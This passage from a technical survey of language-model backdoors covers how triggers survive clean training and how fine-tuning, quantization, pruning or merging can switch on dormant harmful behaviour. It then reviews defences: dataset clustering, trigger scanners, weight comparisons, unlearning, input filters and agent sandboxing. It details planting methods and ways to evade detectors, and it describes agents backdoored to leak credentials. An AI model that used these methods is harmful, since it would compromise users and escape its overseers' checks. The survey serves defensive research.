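| Model that reveals its instructions, Wen and colleagues | No knowledge of the victim's task | About 40% |

The highest figures are in the rows where the attacker knew most, but knowledge can't fully explain the differences. The ordinary coding backdoor did worse than the one by Wen and colleagues, whose victim trained the model for an unrelated task, sorting news items. The two coding attackers had the same information, and the large gap between their results comes from how the second attacker used it.

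Cui, Han and colleagues describe further training on clean film reviews as the worst case for their attacker, because film reviews are the task that contains the backdoor. But the attacker had tuned the trigger to that dataset's gradients, so the P-Trojan result is strong evidence about a victim who uses a well-known public dataset and weaker evidence about one with private data.

The results for the two agents tested by Boisvert and colleagues are more surprising, because nobody had designed their backdoors to survive further training. The victim trained the customer-service agent on up to 5,000 clean examples. Only 70 came from its new job, handling airline bookings, and the rest were general examples of tool use. The web-browsing agent kept its backdoor after training on a clean version of the poisoned dataset.

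Scoring may explain some of the difference from the ordinary coding agents. Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked data at any point in a task, while Zhan and colleagues checked only the agent's next action. The attackers also started from different models and taught them different behaviours, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't isolate the effect of the clean data.

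Wen and colleagues used the length of the input as the trigger. Unlike a rare phrase, this trigger can appear by chance in ordinary training examples, whose normal responses then contradict the backdoor. The researchers tested this by adding such examples to the poisoned data. The ASR of a backdoor that required one exact length was 97% with 20 of these examples and 78% with 100. A backdoor that responded to any input above a certain length still had an ASR of 95%.

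### When a small success rate is enough

An ASR of 7% looks like a failed attack, but an attacker may have many chances. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

| ASR | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 7% | 52% | 97% |
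| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the contexts differ. Zhan and colleagues tested each of their 100 contexts once and always took the model's most likely next token, so 7% is the share of contexts in which the backdoor worked, and repeating a failed context would produce the same failure. An attacker would have to put the trigger in many files, or in one file that many agents open for different jobs. If agents read a poisoned code library in 1,000 separate sessions, and the test contexts are typical of those sessions, a 2% rate means about 20 stolen credential files.

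The damage also depends on the target behaviour. A backdoor that makes a classifier mislabel 2% of triggered reviews is of little use to an attacker, but an attacker who wants a password file may need the backdoor to work only once.

A trigger can also keep working despite a low ASR. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained backdoored agents to respond to a second trigger with a different action. This erased the first backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments. In 19 others, the first trigger still worked but set off the second action, so anyone who checked only for the original action would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

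## Can fine-tuning, compressing or merging a model switch a hidden behaviour on?

An attacker can release a model that behaves well on every input until the victim fine-tunes, quantizes, prunes or merges it, which triggers the harmful behaviour. The backdoors in the previous section, by contrast, already worked when the model was released, and the victim's training usually weakened them.

A backdoor with an input trigger works only when the trigger appears in the model's input. If fine-tuning, compressing or merging is the trigger instead, the victim switches the behaviour on once, and any user can encounter it from then on. The attacker doesn't need to get anything into the model's input, but can't control whether or when the behaviour starts, since some users deploy a model unchanged. An attacker can also combine the two designs, so that an input trigger has no effect until the victim fine-tunes,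 compresses or merges the model.

| Design | Released model, ordinary input | Released model, trigger in input | Processed model, ordinary input | Processed model, trigger in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input trigger | Normal | Harmful | Normal | Harmful if the backdoor survives |
| Processing as trigger | Normal | No input trigger exists | Harmful | No input trigger exists |
| Both | Normal | Normal | Normal | Harmful |

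With the last two designs, a test of the released model finds nothing, even if the tester somehow knows the trigger.

### Good behaviour before the change, harmful behaviour after it

To plant an ordinary backdoor, the attacker minimises one loss on clean inputs and another on triggered inputs, using the same weights for both. Here the inputs can be the same and the weights differ. If $\theta$ stands for the released weights and $T(\theta)$ for the weights after the victim's processing, the attacker minimises

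$$L_{\text{benign}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{harmful}}(T(\theta)).$$

The first term is low when the released model gives proper answers, and the second is low when the processed model gives the attacker's answers.

The attacker doesn't know $T$ exactly, because the victim chooses the method, settings and data, but an approximation is enough. The attacker can treat the processing as a change in the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \delta$, and train the model to be harmful after many different changes similar to the one they expect. The attack then works if the real change falls within the range covered in training.

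If a model had a single weight and behaved well only when that weight was between 0.9 and 1.1, an attacker could release it with the weight at 1.0. Any change larger than 0.1 would then activate the harmful behaviour, whatever caused the change. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Watch Your Steps* when they added random noise to a model they had designed to start advertising a restaurant chain after fine-tuning. The model named the chain in 12% of its answers with noise of size 1 in each layer, and in 99% with noise of size 2.

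*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* proves that a dormant model must lie close enough to the edge of the region of safe weights for merging to move it outside. This is nearly true by definition, but it suggests why ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model.

### Fine-tuning as the trigger

Gloaguen and colleagues simulated the victim's fine-tuning. At each step of the attacker's training, they briefly fine-tuned a copy of the model on general-purpose instructions, measured how harmful the copy had become, and adjusted the original accordingly. They also trained the model to turn harmful when they added noise to its weights.

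They then fine-tuned the finished model on four public datasets, as a victim would. The table shows how often Llama-3.2-3B, a chat model with 3 billion weights, complied with harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Normal model | Attacked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Maths | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

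The normal model is needed for comparison because harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training even in models nobody has tampered with, as Li and colleagues also found. On the programming data, the attack accounts for about 47 of the 90 percentage points.

The advertising attack was less reliable. Two smaller models named the restaurant chain in 11% to 65% of their answers after fine-tuning on maths, programming or medical questions, but in less than 1% after fine-tuning on general instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that the general instruction dataset directly counteracts the behaviour because it consists of ordinary questions answered without advertising. The dataset probably contains too few harmful requests to counteract the jailbreak in the same way. A third behaviour, refusing harmless requests, conflicts with almost any set of useful answers, and it appeared in at most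 about 25% of cases in the main tests. But when the researchers varied one setting of the attack, a model fine-tuned on maths refused 83% of harmless requests.

Knowing the victim's data didn't help this attacker. When the researchers simulated the fine-tuning with the maths, programming or medical dataset, the attack worked worst on victims who used that same dataset. The general-purpose simulation worked better on all three. Keeping the training data private may make it harder to design a trigger that survives fine-tuning, but it offers little protection against this attack.

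The advertising version of the attack seems less robust to the victim's settings than the researchers claim. With training steps twice as large as the default, or a fifth as large, the smallest model named the chain in less than 5% of its answers on every dataset. When the victim trained only a LoRA adapter, the highest rate was 9%, compared with 44% when the victim trained all the weights. These rates are still well above the normal model's near-zero rate, but many victims would get a model that rarely advertised anything.

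The attack also made the models less capable. The jailbreak version of the 3-billion-weight model solved 43% of programming problems in one test set, down from 57%, and 56% of maths problems in another, down from 69%. Someone who compared it with Meta's original would have noticed. An attacker can make up for this by offering a specialised model. In one test, the researchers trained a model in Galician, a language that most models handle poorly, before attacking it. The attacked model scored six points higher than the ordinary model on a Galician benchmark. After it was fine-tuned on medical questions, the attacked model named the restaurant chain in 92% of its answers.

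All of these models had at most 3 billion weights, because simulating fine-tuning at every step takes a lot of computation. Nobody has shown how well the method works on much larger ones.

### Compression as the trigger

Quantization allows a more exact attack. It rounds each weight to one of a few levels, which gives many different weights the same value. For example, if the levels are 0, 0.5 and 1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes 0.5.

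*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described classifiers that turn malicious when a user quantizes them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues extended the idea to generative language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They trained a model to be harmful and calculated how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value. They then trained the model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. When a user quantizes this model with one of the targeted methods, its weights round to the same values as the harmful model's, and the harmful behaviour returns.

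In one test, a coding model wrote secure code 70.5% of the time before the attack and 82.6% afterwards, so the attacked version looked more secure than the original. After 8-bit quantization, the attacked version wrote secure code 2.8% of the time. The tests covered models with up to 7 billion weights, and only quantization methods that round by fixed rules. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) uses the same basic plan of adding the harmful behaviour and then removing it from the full-precision model.

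An attacker can also largely predict which weights a user will prune. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained the harmful behaviour into weights that pruning would probably keep. They then repaired the model using a small share of weights that were likely to be pruned, so pruning deleted the repair. In most of their tests, pruning removed more than 99% of the weights used for the repair.

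An attacked Qwen model with 7 billion weights complied with 9% of harmful requests before pruning and with 51% to 96% afterwards, depending on the pruning method. An unattacked copy complied with 8% to 29% after the same pruning. The attack had practically no effect in one setting, where an attacked Llama model complied with 19.3% of the requests and an unattacked one with 18.7%.

### Merging as the trigger

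Merging is harder for an attacker to anticipate because the victim adds a second model that the attacker may never have seen. An attacker can avoid this problem by supplying both models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, altered pairs of models so that the changes produced an attack only when a user averaged the two. For example, to lower a weight by 1 in the merged model, an attacker could lower it by 5 in one model and raise it by 3 in the other.

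The merged models complied with 72% to 85% of harmful requests, compared with 2% to 24% for merges of the unaltered originals. Some of the altered models were less safe than the originals even before merging, although the paper describes them as about as safe. One Llama 2 model went from complying with 3.1% of harmful requests to 26.3%, and one Llama 3 model from 1.0% to 23.3%, which a safety test would probably reveal. The victim would also have to choose the two models that the attacker prepared. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) needs only one malicious model, but its backdoor is meant to survive merging and doesn't depend on merging to become active.

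### One attack for thirteen methods

An attack designed for one kind of processing usually doesn't work with another. *All-in-One*, a paper from ETH Zurich, tested the pruning attack and found that it activated in 67% of answers after pruning but only 8% after 4-bit quantization. The paper's own attack covers pruning, quantization and merging by replacing the exact calculations with approximations that need less computation.

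They approximate quantization with random noise, and pruning by deleting small weights or whole layers. For merging, averaging a model with another derived from the same base halves the attacker's changes to that base. They therefore train the model to behave well with those changes at full strength and harmfully when the changes are weaker, adding some noise to represent the unknown other model.

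The researchers attacked four models with up to 8 billion weights and gave each of them three target behaviours, one at a time. They then applied 13 methods: five for quantization, five for pruning and three for merging. This made 156 combinations, and in 137 of them the ASR was at least 20%. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Processing | Complies with harmful requests | Names the restaurant chain | Answers in Chinese when the trigger is present |
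|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4) | 76% | 97% | 95% |
| 4-bit quantization (GGUF) | 11% | 92% | 78% |
| Pruning 20% of the weights (Wanda) | 94% | 47% | 46% |
| Removing three layers (ShortGPT) | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Merging (Task Arithmetic) | 98% | 100% | 94% |

The 20% threshold is low, and it doesn't subtract any harm that the same processing would do to an unattacked model. This correction would be small, at least for pruning, because unattacked models in the earlier experiments complied with at most 9% of harmful requests after losing a fifth of their weights.

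Mild changes often failed to activate the attack. The advertising version had an attack success rate of 2% when the researchers pruned only 10% of the weights, and 3% after one kind of 8-bit quantization. But five of the six compression methods that the researchers hadn't prepared for activated the advertising in at least 96% of answers. Both results are consistent with the model behaving well only in a small region around the released weights.

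They hadn't prepared for fine-tuning either. When they fine-tuned the advertising model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, its ASR reached 71% within 100 steps and was still 46% after 1,500. With CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions, the ASR was zero at every check. For the model with the language trigger, the ASR was 88% after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on WikiText and 0% after the same number on CodeAlpaca.

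The researchers don't establish which kinds of data activate the attack. One possible explanation is that CodeAlpaca contains normal answers to requests, which contradict the advertising, while WikiText contains no answers. But CodeAlpaca is the programming dataset that activated the attacks by Gloaguen and colleagues, so a victim can't assume any particular dataset is safe.

### When processing arms a trigger

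The last column of the table shows an example of the combined design. The released Llama model answered in English whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. After 4-bit NF4 quantization, it answered in Chinese 95% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

The victim's fine-tuning can make a trigger start working in the same way. In another experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, an attacked model almost never named the restaurant chain before fine-tuning, even when the prompt contained a certain keyword. After fine-tuning on one of three datasets, it named the chain in 40% to 68% of answers to prompts with the keyword and in at most 0.4% of answers to prompts without it.

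*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* applies this design to safety training. The attacker publishes a model that refuses harmful requests whether or not they contain the trigger, and advertises it as a way to make other models safer. Once a victim merges it with another model from the same base, the merged model is meant to comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger. Unlike in the attack by Li, Zhang and their colleagues, the attacker doesn't need to supply the second model. Instead, the attacker simulates possible partner models during training and concentrates on those that would make the backdoor hardest to activate.

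### Testing the model that will actually run

A safety test is evidence about the weights that the tester ran. If a user downloads a model with good safety scores and quantizes it, those scores no longer describe the weights in use, so the user has to test the model again after processing it. Egashira and colleagues recommend this for quantized models, and also want model-sharing sites to check how the models they host behave after quantization. A site could do that for the most popular formats, but it couldn't test a model that a company has fine-tuned on private data.

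Developers should test a model after the last change they make to it. If they fine-tune a model, test it and then quantize it to save memory, the quantization could activate a behaviour that was dormant during the test. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that the behaviours they planted appear within a few hundred training steps, so a victim who tests early could catch them before finishing a long run. But further training can raise or lower the attack success rate, so an early result doesn't describe the finished model.

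They also suggest a check that takes less compute and comes before any fine-tuning, in which the user quantizes the downloaded model to 4 bits or adds noise to its weights, then tests it. Their advertising model named the restaurant chain in 92% of its answers after 4-bit quantization, but in only 0.4% after 8-bit. Failing this test would be a strong warning, but passing it is only weak evidence that a model is safe, because 4-bit quantization barely activated the pruning attack. An attacker who expected the check could also try to train the model to pass it.

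Adding noise to a model is riskier as a repair than as a test, because a user who doesn't know which attack the model contains could make it worse. In Egashira and colleagues' quantization experiments, adding a little noise before quantizing an attacked model raised its share of secure code from 18.5% to 97.5%. That attack depends on every weight staying within a precise range. But noise of a suitable size activates the fine-tuning attack, and the attack in *All-in-One* uses noise in its training as a substitute for quantization.

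Even a thorough test of the final model can miss behaviour outside the area it covers. A company that fine-tunes a model for medical questions may measure only its medical accuracy and miss the advertising in other answers. To find out whether the supplier is to blame, the company also needs to compare the model with a trusted one that has gone through the same processing. It can decide against deploying a model that complies with harmful requests without making that comparison.

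The combined design is the hardest to catch, because a tester would have to process the model the right way and also give it the right input. After NF4 quantization, the Llama model with the language trigger gave English answers to every test prompt that lacked the trigger, as an unattacked model would.

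## What can the victim check and repair in each scenario?

The possible checks and repairs depend on whether the victim has the training data, the weights, or only the model's input and output text.

### Clustering a dataset

Cui and colleagues found that when BERT trains on poisoned text, its representations of the poisoned examples end up close together and apart from the others. Their filter, CUBE, uses this in three steps:

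1. The victim trains a model on the whole dataset, including any poison, and records the list of numbers with which the model represents each example.
2. One program shortens each list to ten numbers, and another groups examples that lie close together into clusters.
3. For each label, the victim keeps only the largest cluster, then trains a new model on what is left.

The last step assumes that clean examples outnumber poisoned ones under every label. Suppose an attacker poisons 10% of SST-2, the set of short film reviews, and picks the reviews at random. About 3,800 of the 6,920 reviews then have the target label, and 692 of those are poisoned. If the model separates clean from poisoned reviews perfectly, the victim keeps about 3,100 clean reviews with that label and discards the 692 poisoned ones.

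Cui and colleagues tested CUBE at this poison rate on SST-2, HSOL (hateful and harmless posts) and AG's News. Without a filter, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 70% to 100%. The table compares CUBE with an ideal filter that removes all the poison and nothing else.

| Trigger | SST-2, CUBE | SST-2, ideal | HSOL, CUBE | HSOL, ideal | AG's News, CUBE | AG's News, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
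| Inserted word | 15.9% | 12.3% | 100% | 7.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Inserted sentence | 24.0% | 15.4% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Sentence structure | 45.6% | 32.5% | 10.5% | 7.7% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Style | 22.4% | 29.0% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

On SST-2, CUBE cut the ASR of the word trigger from 100% to 16%, close to the 12% that remained with all the poisoned examples removed. BKI, a filter that searches for suspicious words, did equally well in that test but had almost no effect on the triggers based on structure and style. CUBE works on those too because it compares representations instead of words.

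CUBE had no effect against the same word trigger on HSOL. The new model's clean accuracy was still 95%, so the filter must have kept plenty of ordinary posts under both labels. The poisoned posts probably ended up in the same cluster as ordinary ones. A victim who saw only the clean accuracy could not have told that the filter had failed.

### Why is a web corpus harder to clean?

Web text has no labels, so a developer can't keep the largest cluster for each label. It also contains many small groups of similar documents, such as pages in a rare language or manuals for one machine, and a filter that dropped every small cluster would delete them along with the poison. The developer would have to train a model on the poisoned corpus to get the representations to cluster.

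The poison is much rarer as well. If the 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion weights came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, the corpus would have 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones could be enough to make the model produce gibberish. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag about 260,000. That is too many to check by hand, but the developer could discard them unread and lose only about 0.1% of the corpus. It is harder to catch most of the 250 poisoned documents, because the developer doesn't know what they look like and an attacker can respond by posting more.

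Provenance records list where each document came from, when the developer collected it and its fingerprint. They let the developer treat sources differently, for example by saving the most trusted text for the end of training. If someone later finds a poisoned page, the developer can also find everything else that came from the same site, though this works less well against an attacker who spreads comments over thousands of unrelated sites. The records can't show that a document is harmless.

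### A scanner that looks for leaked poison

Someone who downloads a model has no data to filter, but may be able to get some of it back. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. It relies on three signals:

- **Leaked examples.** Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models memorise the poison especially well. When the researchers gave such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
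- **Unusual processing.** The model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Little attention flows from the other words to the trigger, and the output becomes more predictable.
- **Inexact triggers.** Part of the trigger is often enough, and in the smallest model a single token worked about half the time. Experiments in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also activate a backdoor. A scanner therefore only has to find something close enough to work.

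The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model under different sampling settings, looks for fragments that recur in them, and cuts these into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score. Leaving out some corrections, this is

$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x),$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. $A$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, and $H$ is the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token. $D$ is the average log-probability, with the candidate present, of the tokens that the model would have written without it. If the candidate lowers the probability of such a token from 0.5 to 0.001, its logarithm falls from −0.7 to −6.9. A real trigger should make all three terms low.

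The scanner then tries the ten best candidates on further prompts. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical to each other or, for coding models, at least doubles the share of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence and five of the six trained to write insecure code. In one of those five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the real one. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but this result is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 20%.

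The search needs no clean reference model and no knowledge of the trigger or target behaviour. The final decision is less general, because the researchers designed its two tests for the two behaviours they had planted. A backdoor that recommends one company's products, for example, would need a different test.

Microsoft also says that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. The researchers expect the scanner to have trouble with triggers that vary or depend on context, and with models that attackers have trained to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

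Results in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) support the concern about context. The backdoor's trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the series, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting and very short texts, so the full scanner might have found more.

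### Trying candidate triggers one by one

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no clean reference model. They built about 800 backdoored models, each with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights.

The paper's simplest search added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate (ASR). The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger and so couldn't add it to the list. Trying every token in the vocabulary would cover one-token triggers, but testing even 24,000 candidates takes 3.6 million responses, and those tokens form 576 million ordered pairs.

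Searches that use gradients to build a trigger never found the planted one, only general-purpose jailbreaks. The ranked lists had a similar problem, because tokens other than the trigger also produced the behavior. In one Llama model, a typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model trained to recognise harmful prompts, 97% of random tokens changed the answer to "safe", so the trigger's first place in that model's list is uninformative.

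Hughes and colleagues could identify many of these false leads by also measuring how strongly the model's tendency to refuse depends on its weights. Planted triggers usually reduced this dependence by at least a fifth, while most of the random tokens that worked as jailbreaks didn't. The researchers also suggest that a model that random tokens can jailbreak is suspicious in itself. This is weak evidence of a backdoor, since harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safety training, but it may be reason enough not to deploy the model.

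Triggers based on meaning are harder to identify precisely. One model trained to respond to a politician's name also responded to the names of other politicians. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the target behaviour, could recover such triggers from a model's internal values for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to identify and output its own trigger.

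### Reading the trigger from the weights

Running a suspect model carries some risk if it can take actions. Khilar showed in November 2026 that a defender can sometimes find part of the trigger without running it. The method compares the suspect with the base model that the attacker fine-tuned. Let $\Delta W$ be the change in one of the matrices that read a layer's input, and $x_k$ the input that this layer receives for token $k$ in the base model. The size of the change's effect on that token is

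$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W \, x_k \rVert.$$

Ranking tokens by $\sigma$ doesn't work, because all fine-tuning of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. Even two unrelated clean models had rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measured the average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ for each token across about five clean fine-tuned models, and used

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

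Suppose a common token scores 12 in the suspect model, and its scores in clean models average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Its $z$ is 1. A rare token that scores 5 in the suspect model, but averages 2 in clean models with a standard deviation of 0.5, has a $z$ of 6 and ranks far above the common token.

Khilar planted 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, and the method ranked a trigger token first in all of them. But an attacker who knew the method could defeat it by adding $\sigma$ for the trigger's tokens to the training loss as a penalty. The method then named the wrong token in all eight models tested, while the ASR stayed at 100% and clean accuracy didn't change. Another attacker left the first 13 layers out of the backdoor training and filled them with noise or with changes from a clean model. The method failed on all 16 of these models, and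 the noise didn't damage the backdoor.

The method also can't repair a model. When Khilar reset every weight the scan had examined to its original value, the ASR was still 97%, so the scan finds a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism that responds to it. All the tests used models with at most half a billion weights. Another weight-based detector that Khilar cites separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did little better than guessing at 7 billion.

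### Comparing the model with its base

A comparison with the base model can also look for the target behaviour instead of the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways of doing this on Qwen3.5-4B. The most successful breaks each weight change into a sum of simple parts,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

When a layer's internal values match the pattern $v_i$, the change adds the direction $u_i$ to the layer's output with strength $\sigma_i$. The researchers estimated how the later layers would transform each $u_i$ with a large $\sigma_i$, and listed the tokens that direction would make more likely. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of at least one list.

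This method ranked a word that named the backdoor among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, while a real auditor would have to notice it among 16 lists for every layer.

Attackers can evade this method too. If they reorder a layer's internal units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the model works the same but nearly every weight seems to have changed. Training only the matrices that take in a layer's input also hides the backdoor, because the method examines the matrices that produce its output. Comparing the two models' outputs or internal values on ordinary text still works against both tricks, but it fails if the attacker trains the model to match its base whenever the trigger is absent. None of the tested methods worked against every evasion.

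A difference from the base model isn't necessarily a backdoor either. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained harmless models on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that searches the weights for triggers ranked the trigger just as high in the harmless models. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that researchers apparently hadn't tested earlier detectors on clean models with harmless rules as narrow as a backdoor. For example, a company might train a model to answer in a fixed format whenever a prompt contains an order number.

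False alarms are already a practical problem. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested a scanner that can work with or without a reference model. The scanner identified four of five backdoored models but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a victim could not use it to clear a model for deployment.

As with adapters, none of these comparisons can reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

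### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Clean tuning removes some backdoors but not others. A more direct approach is to train the model to ignore one known trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) did this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* and checked whether the model also stopped responding to other triggers. They used six models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, and eight backdoors, which made the models switch language, change tone, write in upper or lower case, or produce a fixed sentence.

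One way to remove a backdoor is to put its trigger into ordinary web text and train the model to continue as if the trigger weren't there. In Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 steps of this training to remove the German backdoor also disabled the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed letter case. The same training without any triggers had no such effect. In Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted two language backdoors during pre-training, removing one also removed the other.

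Removing other kinds of backdoor had little effect on the two that produced a fixed sentence. Microsoft's scanner finds these most easily, so it might complement the removal method, though nobody seems to have tested the two methods together.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant a backdoor and then remove it, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a similar remedy. But each of the eight triggers in Bouger and colleagues' experiments consisted of three rare words, and they acknowledge that the models may have only learned to ignore such phrases. A backdoor triggered by an ordinary file path or a topic might survive.

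The victim also can't easily tell whether the removal worked. Bouger and colleagues could predict this well by measuring how closely the changes inside the model resembled those from removing the other backdoor directly. That measurement requires the other trigger, which the victim doesn't have.

Pruning is a cruder option. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the ASR of backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. The ASR of backdoors that made answers negative fell from 46% to about 26%, with a similar drop in the test score.

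These are the requirements of the main methods for someone who has the weights:

| Method | What it provides | Clean reference model needed? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | A working trigger | No | A test that recognises the target behaviour |
| Token search, Hughes and colleagues | A ranked list of triggers | No | Knowledge of the target behaviour |
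| Reading weights, Khilar | One token of the trigger | Yes, the base model | About five clean fine-tuned models |
| Base comparison, Petrowitsch and colleagues | Words related to the behaviour | Yes, the base model | Someone to interpret the lists |
| Unlearning, Bouger and colleagues | A model with fewer backdoors | No | Further training |

### Filtering the input

Cui and colleagues also tested three filters that check each text as it reaches a BERT classifier:

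- ONION deletes each word in turn and measures how surprising the remaining text is to a separate language model. If the text becomes much less surprising without a word, ONION removes that word.
- STRIP makes several altered copies of the input and compares the classifier's answers. A clean review's label should sometimes change, but a trigger should keep forcing the same label, so STRIP rejects inputs whose labels are unusually stable.
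- RAP adds one specially prepared word to the input. The word should lower the classifier's confidence in the target label for clean text but not for text with a trigger, so RAP rejects inputs whose confidence hardly falls. Preparing the word means changing its embedding, so a customer who can't alter the model can't use RAP.

The table shows the results for the inserted word. Each cell gives the ASR and then the clean accuracy, where every rejected clean text counts as an error.

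| Filter | SST-2 | HSOL | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 91% | 99.8% / 96% | 100% / 95% |
| ONION | 21% / 87% | 24% / 89% | 10% / 90% |
| STRIP | 94% / 87% | 97% / 93% | 93% / 87% |
| RAP | 91% / 89% | 4% / 48% | 34% / 24% |

ONION was the only useful filter here, though it lowered accuracy by four to seven points. It failed against an inserted sentence, which still had an ASR of 72% to 97%, because no single word in a fluent sentence stands out. It also did little against changes in structure or style. STRIP missed almost all triggered texts. RAP caught most of them on HSOL and AG's News but also rejected about half or more of the clean texts. On AG's News, it rejected that many even when the classifier had no backdoor.

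STRIP and RAP also depend on the model choosing from a small set of labels. A chat model can answer a question in many acceptable ways, so a defender would first have to decide which answers count as the same.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An input filter would probably miss the code comment that made Zhan and colleagues' coding agents upload a credentials file. But an agent can steal a file only if it can read the file and send it somewhere. As Tanveer points out, the model only writes a request to use a tool, and the surrounding software controls whether that request is carried out. An operator can therefore limit the damage without even knowing that there is a trigger.

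Under the principle of least privilege, the operator gives the agent only the permissions its current task requires. An agent fixing a bug in one program doesn't need the company's cloud passwords. The operator can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks access to other files and allows connections only to approved addresses. For actions that are hard to undo, such as payments or deletions, the software can require a person to confirm.

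These measures help less the more closely the attack resembles normal work. The customer-service agent that Boisvert and colleagues backdoored needs customers' details to do its job, so they can't be withheld under least privilege, but a list of approved addresses would stop the agent from sending them to an unknown server. Confirmation is weaker against the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, which ran the attacker's program when a user asked to set up software, because a user who expects an installation script may well approve one.

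None of these limits stops a model from giving biased advice. Insecure code can also leave a sandbox as normal output and cause harm after someone deploys it.

### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Some kinds of model can contain undetectable backdoors, under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, considers testers with different levels of access.

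An attacker can backdoor a classifier by adding a check for a digital signature hidden in the input. If nobody can forge a valid signature without the attacker's secret key, a tester who can only query the classifier has no efficient way to find an input on which the backdoored version behaves differently from the original.

If the tester can see all the weights, the proof covers only two kinds of simple network, whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern in it. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. If so, no efficient test can distinguish the attacker's numbers from properly random ones.

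According to Khilar, later researchers extended proofs of this kind to pre-trained image models and some deeper networks. These proofs rule out a scanner that would work on every possible model. However, none of them covers the weights of a trained language model, and they don't imply that the backdoors in current experiments are undetectable.

The proofs also assume that the attacker constructs the weights, which fits someone who releases a model but not someone who only poisons a dataset. Khilar cites an argument that poisoning a dataset is more limited, because the victim's model has to learn the trigger from examples and can't acquire a trigger check that is too hard to learn. For a model behind an API, the result about queries is more directly relevant, because the supplier could put the signature check in ordinary code.

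### What do signatures and provenance records show?

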